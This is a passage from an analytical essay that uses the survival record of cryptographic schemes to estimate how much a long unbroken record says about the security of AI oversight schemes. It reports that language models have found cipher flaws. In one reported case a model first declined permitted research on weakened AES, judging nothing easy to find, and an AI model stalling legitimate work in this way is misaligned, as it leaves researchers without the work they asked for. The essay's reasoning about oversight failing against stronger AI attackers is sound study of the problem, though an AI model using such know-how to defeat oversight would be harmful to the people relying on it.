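Bernstein made his count about four years after NIST's choice. If λ = 0.2, attackers would have found 59% of the flaws by then. A known failure rate of 36% then implies f ≈ 0.60, so the starting credence is 0.40. If λ is about 0.105, attackers would have found only 36% of the flaws, so all 28 schemes would have one. The count is therefore compatible with any starting credence from 0 to 0.64, and choosing one requires judging how quickly attackers find flaws.

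Take λ = 0.2 and a starting credence s = 0.40. A flawed scheme survives t years with probability (1 − λ)^t. The update then works as it did for a partial search for counterexamples:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{unbroken after } t \text{ years})=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-\lambda)^t}.$$

The credence rises to 0.67 after 5 years, 0.86 after 10 and 0.98 after 20.

The years of survival must be ones in which people are seriously trying to break the scheme. If so few people work on it that λ is 0.02, five years of survival raise the credence only from 0.40 to 0.42. Most oversight schemes probably receive scrutiny closer to this level than to that of a finalist in a NIST competition.

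### When the attackers get better

The calculation also assumes that attackers' skill stays the same. Some flaws may be too deep for past attackers to have found. The competition record can't show how common those are, so the 0.40 combines the probability that the scheme is sound with the probability that it has only a deep flaw. Suppose these are 0.30 and 0.10.

| Years unbroken | Credence if deep flaws don't exist | Credence if a deep flaw starts at 0.10 |
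|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

With deep flaws allowed, the credence can never pass 0.75, however long the old attackers keep trying.

Now suppose that new attackers arrive who have a 0.5 chance per year of finding any flaw, deep or not. For a scheme that has gone 20 years unbroken, the chance of a break in the coming year jumps from 0.3% to 13%. If the scheme gets through that year, the credence rises from 0.74 to 0.85, which is more than it gained in the previous ten years. (The 0.10 and the 0.5 are invented, and the size of the jump depends on both.)

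Such a jump seems to be under way. Anthropic reports that within a year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. HAWK is the clearest example. Another is LEA, a cipher for small devices that scrambles its input in 24 rounds. The best published attack on a version weakened to 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, more than anyone could collect. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken.

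In the same work, researchers told the model to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES. It declined at first, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its type. After some prodding, it sped up the best attack on a 7-round version (AES-128 has 10 rounds) by a factor of 200 to 800. The model had treated the cipher's long survival as a reason not to try. If it had been asked for a credence that the known attacks couldn't be improved, the same reasoning would have made its answer too high.

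Developers want an oversight scheme to withstand attacks from AI systems more capable than the people and models that have tested it so far. They should therefore expect its record of withstanding attacks to be weaker evidence of security by the time they depend on it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

HAWK was only a candidate, but Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement of December 5, 2026. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are nevertheless moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead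 of several years from now.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI don't name an algorithm, say how much easier an attack has become, or say whether they found the same weaknesses. They also withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The US government's notices of December 2 don't settle how serious the matter is. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency described "a significant threat" in a notice it issued alone, but in a joint notice, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent.

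A forecaster can't add this to a failure count, because each entry needs a named scheme and a measure of the damage. It is still relevant to the chance of a deep flaw, because some security claims about deployed cryptography were false the whole time people relied on them.

It shows only that these particular weaknesses don't carry over to the post-quantum standards, not that the standards are sound. Most of them depend on lattice problems, and attacks on such problems have been improving for years. Bernstein points to a 2010 proposal that was claimed to take about 2^150 operations to attack. A long series of papers has since greatly reduced that number, each by a little. He describes further speedups from October and December 2025, and a February 2026 paper that cuts a few bits from the work needed to attack ML-KEM, one of the standards. Bernstein has a side in this dispute, since he is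 campaigning against using ML-KEM without an older method alongside it. But his examples support the modest point that a scheme can lose security gradually without anyone announcing a break.

### Where the comparison fails

Cryptographers have agreed since the 1980s on what counts as forging a signature, so NIST could hold all 40 signature candidates to one formal definition of security, although it didn't require proofs that they met it. Researchers have no equally settled definition of success for oversight. One may want the honest side to win on every question, another may want it to win only on average, and a third may care more about what training produces. The failure rate of security claims about signature schemes therefore may not carry over to claims about oversight.

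Even a mature security definition leaves out some attacks. The reference software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, has needed three rounds of emergency patches because attackers could learn secrets from how long it took to run, which the mathematical claim did not cover. The formalization gap is probably wider for oversight. A credence taken from the cryptographic record covers only the formal claim, so a developer would have to lower it further to allow for the gap.

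Breaks are also easier to confirm in cryptography than in alignment. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is an exception, since nobody can run it, and two researchers took nearly a month to check it. To show that a debate protocol has failed, someone must show that the judge accepted a false answer. But people most want such a protocol for questions whose answers they can't check independently, so a protocol could fail repeatedly and still be considered unbroken.
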